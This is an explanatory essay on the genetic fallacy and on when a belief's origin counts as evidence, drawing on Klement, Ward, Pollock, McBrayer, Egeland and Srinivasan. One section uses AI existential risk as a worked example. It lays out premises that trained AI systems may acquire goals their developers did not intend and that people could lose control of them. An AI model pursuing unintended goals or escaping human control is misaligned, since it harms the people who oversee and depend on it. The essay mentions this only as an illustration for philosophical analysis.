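# The Genetic Fallacy and When a Belief's Origin Counts as Evidence

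## What the genetic fallacy is

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief or an argument by its origin when that origin does not bear on whether it is right. The word "genetic" here refers to genesis, the way a thing came about, not to genes. Logicians usually class the error as a fallacy of relevance, in which the reason given is irrelevant to the conclusion. Some facts about origins are relevant, however, and most of the difficulty lies in telling which.

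Nazi Germany banned smoking in public, and when Western countries considered their own bans much later, the tobacco industry quickly reminded them of this precedent. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that the evidence against smoking is overwhelming and doesn't depend on anyone's ideology. Researchers would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed.

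In the other case, a witness tells the police that she saw a man leave a building at ten o'clock, and the police know that she has lied to them before. They doubt the report because it comes from her. They are right to, because her word is the only evidence that the man left at ten, and her past lies make it less reliable.

The industry and the police both discount something because of its source. Only the industry is mistaken, because the case for a smoking ban never depended on trusting the Nazis.

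### Where the term comes from

The idea behind the term predates it. Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton expected a good method of inquiry to both produce new knowledge and validate it, so an account of how one had reached a result was part of the proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, this changed in the nineteenth century, as it became more common to judge hypotheses by their consequences. If a hypothesis is judged only by its consequences, how someone arrived at it does not matter.

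Amia Srinivasan, in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, credits the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel with coining "genetic fallacy" in their 1934 logic textbook. Mortimer Adler had made a similar complaint in 1926, when he objected to the "fallacy of genetic interpretation" in a popular history of philosophy he was reviewing. Cohen and Nagel described two fallacies. The first is to assume that whatever is logically simplest must have come first in time, and so to invent a history of language, religion or the social contract from what "primitive" man must have done. The second is the converse mistake of substituting the actual history of a science or an institution for an analysis of its logical structure. The present use of the term grew out of the second.

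The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach supplied the vocabulary that later writers used to explain what is wrong with the genetic fallacy. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he distinguished how a thinker finds a theorem, which he called the context of discovery, from how the thinker presents it to the public, which he called the context of justification. For example, the chemist August Kekulé claimed to have thought of the ring structure of benzene in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. The dream belongs to the context of discovery. It is not evidence for or against the ring structure, as the Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* notes, and chemists had to test the hypothesis by other means.

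Reichenbach seems to have had a pressing reason to draw the distinction. He wrote the book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin, while the Nazis were condemning theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. Srinivasan, following the philosopher Ronald Giere, says he wanted an account of science on which nobody could reject a theory because a Jew had proposed it. She adds drily that if Reichenbach was right, this history has no philosophical interest.

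Philosophers have argued ever since about how to draw the distinction. Most do not treat it as a division between earlier and later stages, since a scientist may keep developing an idea while testing it for years. The same thing can also belong to both contexts. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, borrows an example from Larry Wright in which a driver hears a clunking noise and comes to believe that the car needs servicing. The noise is both the cause of the belief and a good reason for it. Ward describes the error as assuming that an account of how someone came to hold a belief automatically settles whether the belief has good grounds. Such an account sometimes helps to settle that, but someone has to show why it does.

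### Rival definitions

Once the term had left the philosophy of science, logicians used it in different ways. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, found that logic textbook writers disagree about whether the fallacy includes accepting a belief because of its origin. Werkmeister, Freeman and Yanal apply the term to any evaluation of a belief by its causes or history, including calling a doctrine true because its source is noble. Huppé and Kaminsky, and later Churchill, apply it only to attempts to reject a belief, as does Bradley Dowden in a more recent online textbook, LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*. Morris Engel defines the fallacy as condemning a source, but his reason for calling it a fallacy, that an idea's origin is irrelevant to its viability, would rule out praise just as firmly.

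An example from Klement makes the narrow definition hard to defend. A politician adopts a position on gun control because a study shows that her constituents will not elect her otherwise. It does not follow that her position is wrong. Now suppose the position costs her campaign contributions and she adopts it anyway. People may admire her courage, but it does not follow that her position is right. Both inferences fail for the same reason, so it would be odd to have a name for only one.

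The textbooks also differ over how the genetic fallacy relates to the ad hominem argument, which replies to a claim or argument by citing facts about the person who made it. Irving Copi's 1953 textbook treats the genetic fallacy as a kind of ad hominem, while the Friesian School's *Forms of the Genetic Fallacy* treats ad hominem as a form of the genetic fallacy. In Dowden's example, a senator charges that the president had advance signals of an international crisis and failed to act, and the president replies that the charge is "politically motivated". Dowden accepts ad hominem, avoiding the issue, and genetic fallacy as labels for this reply.

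The genetic fallacy and the ad hominem fallacy are probably best treated as overlapping. The tobacco industry's point about Nazi Germany concerned the history of a policy, not the people proposing it decades later. A sneer at a speaker's clothes is about the person and has nothing to do with how the belief arose. The president's reply falls in the overlap because the senator's motive is both a fact about her and a supposed cause of what she said.

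Definitions also raise the question of whether to call reasoning from origins a fallacy from the start. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in the handbook *Bad Arguments*, describes the error as drawing a conclusion from origin alone, but says only that someone who does so "may have" committed it. Klement avoids this problem by starting with a neutral term, "genetic reasoning", which covers any attempt to support or discredit a belief or argument by how it came about. The genetic fallacy is then genetic reasoning in which the origin cited does not support the conclusion drawn from it. Under this definition, identifying the fallacy requires checking whether the origin supports the conclusion, not just noticing that the argument mentions an origin.

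Boudry goes further and would abandon the concept. He sees no principled line between reasons for a belief and causal explanations of it, and he holds that only a person with a rock-solid independent justification can call the belief's causal history irrelevant. He is right that the form of the argument doesn't determine whether it is a good one. But his condition for irrelevance looks too strict. Nobody has a rock-solid case on gun control, yet the politician's electoral worries still aren't evidence about whether her policy would work.

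### Truth, justification and reliability

A critic who brings up a belief's origin may be attacking its truth or its justification, meaning how good someone's grounds are for holding it. Truth depends only on the belief's content. Klement observes that if the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true whether a priest or a convict holds it, and whether it came from looking or from a blow to the head. But origin can affect justification, since the person who looked has good grounds for the same true belief that the person with the head injury holds without any.

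Much of the puzzlement about genetic reasoning comes from confusing whether a belief is true with whether it is justified. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes remarked that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods that looked like horses. He meant that the Greeks pictured their gods in human form only because they were human. Srinivasan points out that even if this were so, the gods could still resemble humans. Yet the remark still seems to count against the Greeks' belief. It threatens their justification, because they had formed the belief in a way that gave them no particular reason to expect it to be true.

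Writers disagree about whether Sigmund Freud's account of the origin of religious belief counts against that belief. Freud traced religious belief to a childish need for protection and concluded, as Ward reports, that people are not justified in holding it. Dowden says that Freud would commit the genetic fallacy if he declared a patient's reasons for believing in God faulty because she needed a father figure. Boudry thinks that such an account, if it were correct, would undermine the belief. The two perhaps disagree less than they seem to, because Dowden's patient has reasons that Freud ought to examine, while Boudry has in mind believers who lack strong independent evidence and whose belief may rest on nothing more than a discreditable cause.

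What makes one way of forming beliefs better than another is, roughly, how often it gets things right. Klement sorts such processes into three kinds, which he puts to work in a series of argument forms:

- A reliable process yields mostly truths. His model case is a person with perfect eyesight looking at a medium-sized object, in broad daylight, from three to ten feet away.
- An unreliable process yields truths no more often than chance. Wishful thinking is one example, and asking a magic eight-ball (a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions) is another.
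- An anti-reliable process yields mostly falsehoods. A teenager who resolves to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe may be using one, if his parents are sensible people.

People easily confuse the last two. An eight-ball gives the right answer half the time, so learning that a belief came from one shows that the believer has no grounds for it, but not that the belief is likely to be false. Only an anti-reliable source would be evidence of that, and such sources are rare.

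How often a guess is right also depends on the question. The chance is one in two only when there are two equally likely answers. A very detailed prediction can fail in so many ways that a guess will nearly always be wrong. This is presumably why Klement counts trust in an astrologer's detailed forecast as anti-reliable and trust in the usual vague horoscope as merely unreliable.

### Testimony, argument and defeat

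The police could fairly hold the witness's record against her because she was giving testimony, a claim that hearers are meant to accept on the speaker's word. An argument, by contrast, consists of premises and a conclusion, and the hearer can check whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows. Facts about the speaker bear on testimony, as the Fallacy Files page explains, but a speaker's honesty doesn't determine whether an argument is valid.

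Most real speeches contain some of each. Anyone can inspect the reasoning that connects a premise to a conclusion, but the hearer may have to take the premise itself on trust. In Dowden's example, if the only evidence that the president had advance signals is the senator's own word, then her wish to beat him in a primary is a fair reason to be cautious about that premise, but not to doubt the inference from "he had warning and did nothing" to "he bears some responsibility".

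Caution is appropriate because support from a source is usually defeasible, meaning that it is real but further information can weaken or cancel it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* contrasts this with deductive validity, where true premises guarantee the conclusion and no extra premise can undo that guarantee. In Klement's example, an onlooker sees a man in a business suit walk into a convenience store and reasonably infers that he will buy something. The inference stops being reasonable once the onlooker notices that the man is also wearing a ski mask and holding a pistol.

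In *Justification and Defeat*, the philosopher John Pollock (1994) names two ways that further information can take away the justification for a belief. He starts from an object that looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false. If a trustworthy friend who has seen the object in daylight says that it is white, that report is a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the grounds for the belief do not support it, and it leaves open whether the belief is true. Pollock's example is the discovery that red lamps are shining on the object. Both white and red things look red under red lamps, so the discovery removes the reason for thinking that the object is red without giving a reason to think that it is some other colour.

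Like the red lamps, the witness's history of lying undercuts her report. The police go back to whatever they had reason to believe before she spoke, but they gain no reason to think the man stayed inside. Video of him at his desk at half past ten would give them one, and so would rebut her report. When a fact about a belief's origin counts against the belief, it is usually an undercutting defeater, and people who treat it as a rebutting one claim more than they have shown.

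### An argument for AI risk and three dismissals

Genetic reasoning is common in disputes over existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A basic argument for taking that possibility seriously is as follows.

1. Developers may build AI systems that far surpass people at most of the work by which people shape the world, such as science, engineering, persuasion and strategy.
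2. These systems may end up with goals that their developers did not intend, since training rewards good behaviour and quite different goals can produce the same behaviour in training.
3. Companies or governments may deploy the systems anyway, because nobody has noticed the fault or because they fear that a rival will go first.
4. People could then lose control of the systems, and the loss could be fatal or permanent.

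Therefore, AI may cause an existential catastrophe.

The conclusion is only that this may happen. Its likelihood depends on all four premises together. Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets a probability of one in sixteen, and someone who finds the second premise far-fetched gets a much lower one. Critics can contest any of the four with evidence about AI systems or the organisations that build them.

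Other critics talk about the people who put the premises forward rather than the premises themselves. The following three dismissals are invented but of a familiar type. The first mentions effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

- Movement: "The idea that AI could wipe us out comes from effective altruists, who have strange views about the far future. We can ignore it."
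- Funding: "The researchers who warn about extinction live on grants from a few rich donors who already believe in it. Their work is worthless."
- Motive: "AI executives talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful and invites rules that would shut out competitors. So the danger isn't real."

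## Stating what an appeal to origin is meant to show

Judging an appeal to origin requires knowing what the speaker wants it to show, and quite often the speaker hasn't decided. Someone who says of AI risk that "the danger isn't real" is claiming that a conclusion is false. "Their work is worthless" is less clear, since it could mean that the researchers are wrong or only that nobody should rely on them. "We can ignore it" is vaguer still, because people ignore claims that are false, claims that nobody has supported and claims they are too busy to think about.

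The first step is therefore to write the appeal out as an argument. It will have a premise about origin, which the speaker usually states, and a conclusion, which may need sharpening. It will also need a premise that connects the two, and speakers hardly ever state that one. The dismissal that cites the motives of AI executives comes out like this:

1. AI executives say that AI could cause human extinction because saying so is good for business.
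2. Whatever executives say because it is good for business is false.
3. Therefore, AI could not cause human extinction.

Few people would state the connecting premise outright, and it has counterexamples. Drug companies promote their painkillers as effective because doing so is good for business, and many painkillers do work. The speaker may then fall back on a weaker conclusion, such as that the executives' word is no reason to believe in the danger. This argument is better, but it is a different one and leaves open whether the danger is real.

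### Four possible conclusions

Suppose a man believes his town's tap water is unsafe. He got the idea from a water-filter company's leaflet, and a neighbour points this out. The neighbour might be trying to show any of four things.

- The belief is false, and the water is safe. This follows only if what filter companies say about tap water is usually false.
- The man is unjustified in believing that the water is unsafe. To show this, the neighbour has to show that the man has nothing to go on except the leaflet, and that the leaflet isn't good enough.
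- A premise of the man's argument lacks support. Perhaps he argues that the water contains more lead than the law allows, and that so much lead is dangerous. The neighbour agrees about the danger of lead but points out that the figure for this town comes only from the leaflet.
- The matter needs a closer look. For this it is enough that the company has a reason to exaggerate and that somebody could test the water.

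One of these conclusions can be true when another is not. If the man's sister is a chemist and has tested the water, he may be justified even though the leaflet is worthless. The neighbour needs much more evidence to show that the water is safe than to show that somebody should test it. It is easy to argue for the test and then carry on as if the water were safe.

### The man who says that someone is watching him

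Ward discusses several examples that show how hard it is to infer from a belief's origin that it is false. In one, Andy, who has paranoid schizophrenia, says that someone is closely monitoring all his daily activities. A critic reasons as follows.

1. Andy claims that someone is closely monitoring all his daily activities.
2. The main reason he claims this is that he has paranoid schizophrenia, and the belief is a symptom of it.
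3. Therefore, his claim is false.

Suppose that, unknown to the critic, people worried about Andy really are monitoring him. Both premises are still true but the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid.

The critic might answer that he meant only to show that the claim is probably false. Ward thinks the argument is weak even by this standard, because people who care about Andy are more likely to keep an eye on him if they know of his illness. The argument would be stronger if Andy had no close friends, if nobody took much interest in his welfare and if the illness had begun only recently.

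Ward may make the critic's position look worse than it is. Andy's claim is probably false, since hardly anyone, even among the seriously ill, is closely watched all day. But it was improbable before anyone mentioned the diagnosis. Ordinarily, a person's word would be some reason to believe such an unusual claim. The diagnosis removes that reason without adding a reason to disbelieve the claim, so the critic has mistaken an undercutting defeater for a rebutting one.

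### Adding the missing premise

The critic can make his argument valid by adding the premise that a person's claim is false whenever paranoid schizophrenia is the main reason for it. As Ward points out, anyone can make any invalid appeal to origin valid in this way. But the new premise is false. It fails, for instance, if Andy's relatives are watching him. The argument is now valid but unsound, meaning the conclusion follows from the premises but at least one premise is false.

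A more cautious critic could instead say that most such claims are false. That might be right, but only if the illness is an anti-reliable source of beliefs, and Ward sees no reason to assume that it is. Until someone has evidence for the premise, the argument is "quite useless" for establishing its conclusion, a phrase Ward takes from the logician C. L. Hamblin.

His arithmetic example makes the point more sharply. Jason argues that the cube root of 27 is greater than 2 because it is 3, and 3 is greater than 2. He believes it is 3 mainly because he hit his head as a child. A critic claims that any belief that comes mainly from a childhood head injury is false, and concludes that the cube root of 27 is not 3. But 3 × 3 × 3 is 27, so Jason's belief is a counterexample to the critic's premise.

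Nearly every universal premise of this sort fails in the same way. Such a premise amounts to the claim that a certain kind of cause never produces a true belief, so a single true belief with that cause refutes it. Bumps on the head, bribes, dreams and bad teachers all sometimes produce true beliefs.

In another of Ward's examples, Jason argues that dolphins are fish because every animal that lives in the ocean is a fish and dolphins live in the ocean. He believes the premise about ocean animals because his teachers, who knew nothing about dolphins, taught it to him. This is a good reason to be wary of the premise. But the conclusion does follow from the premises, and where Jason learned one of them has no bearing on that.

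Discrediting the premise also wouldn't show that the conclusion was false. If Jason's argument were about herring instead of dolphins, he would have the same ignorant teachers and the same false premise, but his conclusion would be true. Discrediting a premise removes one argument for a conclusion, and there may be others.

Ward connects the mistake with the philosopher Gilbert Harman's distinction between implication, which is a relation between statements, and inference, which is something a person does. This distinction is much like Reichenbach's. Jason's teachers help explain his inferences, but they don't affect what his premises imply.

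### Challenging a premise

Appeals to origin rarely show that a belief is false, so Ward suggests that people who make them are usually better understood as making a more modest point. Anyone who offers an argument assumes that its premises are true, and the critic uses the history of a premise to question that assumption. The critic concludes that either some premise is false or nobody yet has a good reason to assume that it is true. The arguer can then show that the premise is true, replace it with a better one or give up the argument. Even if the premise is shown to be true, people have now examined something that was not obvious.

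Ward uses himself as an example. If he were disposed to distrust anything a Republican says about the environment, other people should be careful about accepting what he says about Republican environmental policy, though it wouldn't follow that he is wrong. Similarly, he says that when medical researchers take money from a drug company and publish results that favour its product, their funding is a reason to examine their claims and methods more critically, but it doesn't show that the results are incorrect. He insists that critics must make such criticisms case by case and cannot use them to dismiss a whole tradition of inquiry.

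Citing a belief's origin only to request a closer look at a premise may seem too weak to be useful. Every premise could benefit from a closer look, so a critic who does no more than ask for one has told us nothing. The critic could also keep asking forever, whatever the answers.

On the modest reading, the challenge has less force the more other support the premise has and the more easily people can check it. Anyone can answer the challenge about the cube root by doing a multiplication, after which Jason's head injury doesn't matter. In the dolphin case, he has only his teachers' word that every ocean animal is a fish, so once he learns how little they knew, he should stop relying on that premise until he has found out more. The reader of a drug trial cannot rerun it and depends on the researchers for the numbers, so the challenge may be a good reason for her to hold off until somebody independent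 has seen the data.

It also matters who has to do the checking. Ratcliffe (2025), in *Out of the Fly-Bottle*, defends this kind of criticism by quoting the philosopher Hanno Sauer, who says such arguments are "essentially about moving the burden of proof around". The burden can also move back to the critic. If the drug company releases its data and independent statisticians get the same result, a critic who still brings up the funding has to find something wrong with the data.

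A critic who concludes that a premise is "either false or unsupported" should also say which he means. If his only evidence is that the premise came from a poor source, he has shown at most that it is unsupported, and he should leave "false" out.

### Debunking a belief

Some critics use a debunking argument, which tries to show that the believer is unjustified because what caused the belief had no connection with its truth. This goes further than asking for a closer look at the belief, but it doesn't claim that the belief is false. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* (Egeland, 2022) starts from the usual form of this argument.

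1. A person holds a belief because of a certain method of forming beliefs.
2. That method is defective.
3. Therefore, the belief is irrational.

The argument is valid, but Egeland complains that it isn't very informative, since all the difficulty lies in the word "defective". He proposes to talk about reasons instead. A motivating reason is whatever actually leads a person to believe something. A normative reason is something that counts in favour of believing it. If a juror thinks the defendant guilty because she dislikes his face, that is a motivating reason but not a normative one. If she slept through the fingerprint evidence, that evidence is a normative reason that has not motivated her at all. His version of the argument is this:

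1. A person believes something for a certain motivating reason.
2. That reason is not a normative reason, or other evidence defeats it, or the person has not properly based the belief on it.
3. Therefore, the person's belief is unjustified.

"Reason" here has to cover everything that moves the person to believe. Otherwise a critic could discredit one reason while another good one still supported the belief. The least clear part of the scheme is the possibility that someone has a good reason but fails to base the belief on it properly. Philosophers disagree about whether this can happen.

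Egeland's example of a motivating reason that isn't a normative one is Freud's account of religion. In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), Freud remarked that it would be very nice if there were a benevolent God, a moral order in the universe and an afterlife, and found it striking that all this is "exactly as we are bound to wish it to be". As a debunking argument, his account looks like this:

1. People believe in God because they wish for a powerful protector, as a helpless child does.
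2. Wishing that something were so is not a reason to think that it is so.
3. Therefore, people who believe in God for this reason are unjustified in believing.

The argument is not evidence against God's existence, and Egeland says that a debunker who claimed it was would commit the genetic fallacy. The premise about wishing is hard to deny, and religious people themselves accept it when thinking about other matters.

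The weak point is the claim that the wish causes the belief. Freud's evidence in this passage is that the belief matches the wish. But most parents want their children to love them, believe that they do, and have years of good evidence for it. A match between wish and belief is only a reason to suspect that the wish causes the belief.

Even if Freud were right about a particular believer's psychology, she might have other grounds for her belief. Suppose a theologian knows a good argument for the existence of God but believes only because she needs comfort. Egeland would say that her belief lacks doxastic justification, because she doesn't hold it for a good reason. She still has propositional justification, because good grounds are available to her whether or not she uses them. A critic couldn't show from her psychology alone that she has no good grounds. He would have to examine every reason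 she has, including the theological argument.

### When the cause is also the evidence

Whether a debunking argument works depends a good deal on whether the cause it cites is also the believer's evidence. In *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, McBrayer (2018) uses this distinction as the main division among genealogies, his word for causal explanations of beliefs.

He imagines a driver who believes that her tank is full because the fuel gauge reads "full". Seeing the gauge both caused her belief and is her evidence for it. If a friend checks the gauge and finds that it works, she has more reason to think the tank is full. If the friend finds that someone has cut the wire between the tank and the gauge, so that the needle moves freely, this undercuts her belief. She should stop believing that the tank is full, but she has no reason to think it is empty. The friend might instead find that the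 factory fitted the float wrongly, so that the gauge reads "full" when the tank is empty and "empty" when it is full. This undercuts her belief by removing her reason for it, and also rebuts it by giving her a reason to think the tank isn't full. Philosophers had commonly assumed that a single piece of information could not do both.

Kekulé relied on experiments, not his dream, as evidence for the ring structure of benzene, so facts about dreams could not undercut that evidence. If dreams about chemistry were usually wrong, his dream would be a small reason to think that benzene was not a ring, but the experiments would easily outweigh it. If such dreams were right no more often than chance, his dream would not be evidence either way.

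| The cause is | If it is also the believer's evidence | If it is not the believer's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | It strengthens the evidence | It adds a new reason for the belief |
| Unreliable | It undercuts the belief | It changes nothing |
| Anti-reliable | It undercuts and rebuts the belief | It rebuts the belief |

The genetic fallacy often consists of citing an unreliable cause that the believer never relied on as evidence, and expecting it to change something.

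One of McBrayer's own examples doesn't seem to fit his scheme. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. A man with this belief discovers that somebody once slipped him the pill. The pill has no connection with the truth, and the man never thought of it as evidence, so under the scheme the discovery should change nothing. Yet McBrayer says that if the man knows little history, he should suspend judgement, at least until he has looked it up. A historian who has studied the Napoleonic wars and toured the battlefield can go on believing it almost as before.

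These verdicts are surely right, probably because the first man did have evidence of a sort. He seemed to remember that Napoleon lost, and he assumed he had learned this at school or from a book. The pill undercuts that apparent memory, which was his only evidence. So to tell which column a case falls in, a critic should ask what the believer would say if pressed, and should count vague memories as well as arguments.

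Debunkers don't always ask what their appeal to a belief's origin is meant to show. McBrayer discusses Joseph Bulbulia's argument that belief in gods would be widespread whether or not gods existed, so the fact that it is widespread is no evidence that it is true. McBrayer accepts the reasoning but calls it a "hollow victory", because hardly any believers defend their faith by pointing out how many people share it.

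The cause of a belief can also be unclear. Some psychologists think that people have a mental mechanism for detecting other agents, which makes them suspect that somebody is there whenever the bushes rustle. It gives many false alarms, and some writers trace belief in gods and spirits to it. McBrayer asks whether the mechanism is reliable, and finds that the answer depends on which beliefs one counts. People are usually right when they think that another human being is nearby, but the record is terrible if one counts only beliefs about fairies, goblins, trolls and the like. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and they have not agreed on a solution. A debunker who says that a belief came from an unreliable source has to say what he counts as part of that source, and why.

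### The objection that every belief has causes

Philosophers have recently written a great deal about the contingent origins of beliefs, meaning origins that could easily have been different, but Coliva (2025), in *Deep disagreements and the genealogical challenge*, finds that they do not agree on how much such origins matter. One reason is that debunking arguments risk discrediting too many beliefs. Srinivasan (2015), in *The Archimedean Urge*, notes that she believes Paris is the capital of France only because she exists, has the concepts of Paris and France and had someone to teach her the fact. If a belief were discredited whenever the person might not have held it, nobody would know anything. Egeland makes the same point by noting that most people would think the earth was flat if a tribe of flat-earthers had raised them, which gives them no reason to doubt that it is round.

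The objection defeats any argument from contingency alone, because "You only believe that because of where you grew up" is true of many well-supported beliefs. A debunker has to say what is wrong with the particular cause of a belief, and philosophers have looked for a general principle that would identify the bad causes.

Joyce proposed that a belief loses its justification when a complete explanation of why someone holds it doesn't presuppose that it is true. Egeland takes a counterexample from Shaun Nichols. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier believed that heat was a substance called caloric. The best explanation of his belief can't presuppose that caloric exists, because there is no such substance, but his evidence could still have justified the belief.

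Another proposal is that a belief is unjustified if the person would have held it even if it were false. The philosopher Roger White replies with the example of a jury that has fingerprints, eyewitnesses and matching DNA. If conspirators had framed the defendant and planted all this evidence, the jurors would still have believed that he was guilty and that there was no conspiracy. By this test, they could never be justified in rejecting the conspiracy theory, and so could never justifiably convict him.

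Other writers ask whether a belief could easily have been false. Egeland imagines a girl who asks her mother where babies come from. The mother plans to say that storks bring them but, to her own surprise, tells the truth. The girl came very close to believing the stork story, but she is still justified in believing what her mother told her.

Egeland concludes that there is no special principle to find. A debunking argument is an ordinary argument that somebody's reasons are bad, and it uses an account of the belief's origin as evidence. This seems to be the right answer to the objection. Beliefs about capital cities and wishful beliefs about the universe both have causes, but teachers and atlases are good reasons for belief and wishing is not. Freud's argument doesn't even depend on contingency, since he thought people were bound to have the wish. The drawback of this answer is that the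 debunker has to argue about the quality of the reasons in each case.

He also has to show that the cause he cites still operates. Queloz (2018), in *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons*, raises a similar issue about practices. Sometimes a history shows that people had good reason to adopt a practice because it met a need. Bernard Williams explained the value people place on sincerity and accuracy in this way. Citing such a history isn't a genetic fallacy, since the need is itself a reason for the practice. But the conditions that made the practice useful may have since disappeared, a problem Queloz calls continuity failure. He proposes looking for needs that people still have.

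A woman may have begun to believe in God as a frightened child but believe at forty because of arguments she has read since. Freud's explanation, that belief in God comes from a wish for protection, would then be correct about how her belief began but irrelevant to why she holds it now. It would count against her present belief only if that wish still sustained it.

### The objection that debunkers have causes too

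A debunking argument can also apply to the debunker's own beliefs. Every such argument relies on a premise about what knowledge or justification requires, for example that people don't know something if they could easily have been wrong about it. Srinivasan remarks that people are much more likely to accept this particular premise if they trained in philosophy at Oxford in recent years. If an accident of upbringing discredits a person's moral or religious beliefs, an accident of training ought to discredit the debunker's premise. By his own standards, the debunker then has no reason to accept his argument and can give no one else a reason to accept it.

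Ratcliffe presents a related difficulty as a dilemma. To say that a way of forming beliefs is unreliable, the debunker needs to know how often the beliefs it produces are true. If he judges those beliefs himself, he assumes that many of them are false, which is what he was supposed to show. If he checks them by another method, someone can ask how he knows that method is reliable, and can then question his answer in the same way.

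This objection is a serious problem for sweeping debunking arguments but only a minor one for local ones. The friend who investigates the fuel gauge can put a rod in the tank, and since he and the driver both trust the rod, neither needs to worry about an endless series of checks. A philosopher who wants to debunk all moral beliefs at once can check them only against other moral beliefs, and other philosophers dispute his premises. Freud's argument about a particular believer is closer to the local kind in this respect, because it relies only on the principle that wishing is not evidence, which his opponents already accept.

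A local argument can still undermine the belief of the person who makes it, if that belief has the same kind of cause. A man who tells his neighbour "you are only religious because your parents were" may be an atheist because his parents were. If inheriting a view from one's parents leaves the neighbour unjustified, it leaves the man unjustified too. He needs either a different criticism or a further reason for his atheism, and if he has such a reason, he should ask whether his neighbour has one too.

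Srinivasan doesn't think the charge of self-defeat fully answers debunkers. An argument can defeat itself and still have a true conclusion. In her 2015 paper, she adds that the debunker may be relying on his opponents' own principles, in which case they have a problem whether or not he is entitled to raise it. For example, someone who doesn't believe in astrology can show an astrologer that two of her forecasts conflict by her own rules.

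She also points out that when people hold on to a belief that others with different upbringings reject, they have to suppose that they were luckier in their upbringing than the others were. Sometimes this is quite reasonable. The theologian William Paley, who died four years before Charles Darwin was born, thought that living things showed the work of a designer. People now know better because they were born later, and it is fair to call this luck. Paley would probably have changed his mind if he could have seen Darwin's evidence.

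Srinivasan is less comfortable saying the same about a sincere Catholic theologian who disagrees with her about the morality of homosexuality. The theologian may know the same facts and have thought about them just as carefully, and she doubts that argument alone would persuade him. She still thinks she is right, but her only reason for thinking that she is the lucky one is that homosexuality is permissible, which is what he denies.

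## Testing whether the origin bears on truth

The second step, after writing out an appeal to origin as an argument, is to check whether the origin bears on the conclusion. Some writers think it never does when the conclusion is about truth. The Friesian School treats this as a general principle of logic that applies in ethics as much as in astronomy. On this view, cultural and psychological facts may explain why people think racism is evil, but they have no bearing on whether it is.

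In *The Genetic Fallacy*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky finds this sort of view very strange, because he can't see what could make a belief reliable other than its causes. His example is the chess computer Deep Blue. People can't work through all the positions it searches, so if they trust its moves, it's because they understand the program that chooses them.

Both sides are partly right. The position on the board, not the program, makes a move good. But the way the program chooses moves is evidence that the move is good, and a player who ignored that evidence would lose a lot of games. Similarly, a belief's origin hardly ever makes the belief true or false, but it can be evidence of either if it has the right connection with the facts.

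Klement tries to say what that connection has to be. He sets out seven forms of argument from a belief's origin that he thinks are not fallacious, and an eighth that can be used to answer some of the others.

| Form | What the arguer says about the belief's origin | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fact that makes the belief true helped to cause it | The belief is true |
| 2 | A highly reliable process produced it | The belief is probably true |
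| 3 | A fact that makes the belief false helped to cause it | The belief is false |
| 4 | A highly anti-reliable process produced it | The belief is probably false |
| 5 | Some other fact helped to cause it, and that fact makes the belief likely to be true | The belief is probably true |
| 6 | The best explanation of the belief is that the fact that makes it true helped to cause it | The belief is probably true |
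| 7 | The best explanation of the belief is that a highly reliable process produced it | The belief is probably true |
| 8 | Somebody has argued from the best explanation of the belief, but a different explanation is better | That person's argument is unsound |

Some philosophers hold that knowledge requires a causal link to the fact, and others hold that justification requires a reliable process. Klement's forms don't depend on either theory. Someone who rejects both can still agree that if a person with good eyesight looks at a cat in daylight and comes to believe it is on the mat, the cat is probably on the mat.

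### Causal links to the fact

The arguments that cite the fact itself are deductively valid. If the cat's being on the mat helped cause a woman's belief that it is there, then the cat is on the mat. Arguing that a belief is false in this way requires stranger circumstances. Klement imagines a set of mirrors that makes whatever is under the mat appear to be on top of it. The cat's being under the mat then causes her to believe it is on the mat, and anyone who knows about the mirrors can infer that she is wrong.

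Beliefs about beliefs are a special case because their own origin can disprove them. If a blow to the head convinces a man that all beliefs come from perception, his belief is false, since it came from the blow.

Many good beliefs have no causal link to the facts that make them true. Korman and Locke, in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, give the example of Sonny, who believes the sun will rise tomorrow. Tomorrow's sunrise hasn't happened yet, so it can't have caused his belief. Klement's fifth form deals with cases like this. Past sunrises caused Sonny's belief, and if the sun has risen every day so far, it will probably rise tomorrow. The same goes for someone who believes the cat is on the mat because it usually sits there at this time of day.

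So it is a weak objection to say only that the fact itself played no part in causing a belief. The critic also has to rule out other causes that would make the belief likely to be true.

### Why it is harder to show that a belief is false

Klement thinks a belief's origin can support it much more often than show that it is false. The main reason is that a bad origin usually has no connection with the facts. If a belief comes from a magic eight-ball, for example, its origin gives it no support, but the belief may be true or false.

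Korman and Locke give a more realistic example. Nysha reads in a book that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia. She then learns that the author made the whole book up and has never been to Namibia, read anything about it, or spoken to anyone who has been there. She should give up the belief, but she has no reason to think that Namibia has no monarchs, because an author who doesn't know which butterflies live in a country can't deliberately avoid naming them.

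A source that is usually wrong about yes-or-no questions has to be connected with the truth about as closely as an accurate source is. A prisoner who wants to lead an enemy patrol into a minefield has to know where the mines are. If he doesn't, he may lead the patrol safely across by accident. Anti-reliable sources are therefore rare, and they usually involve a deceiver who knows the facts or a device that somebody has wired backwards. Klement adds people who believe the opposite of what they perceive or what experts say.

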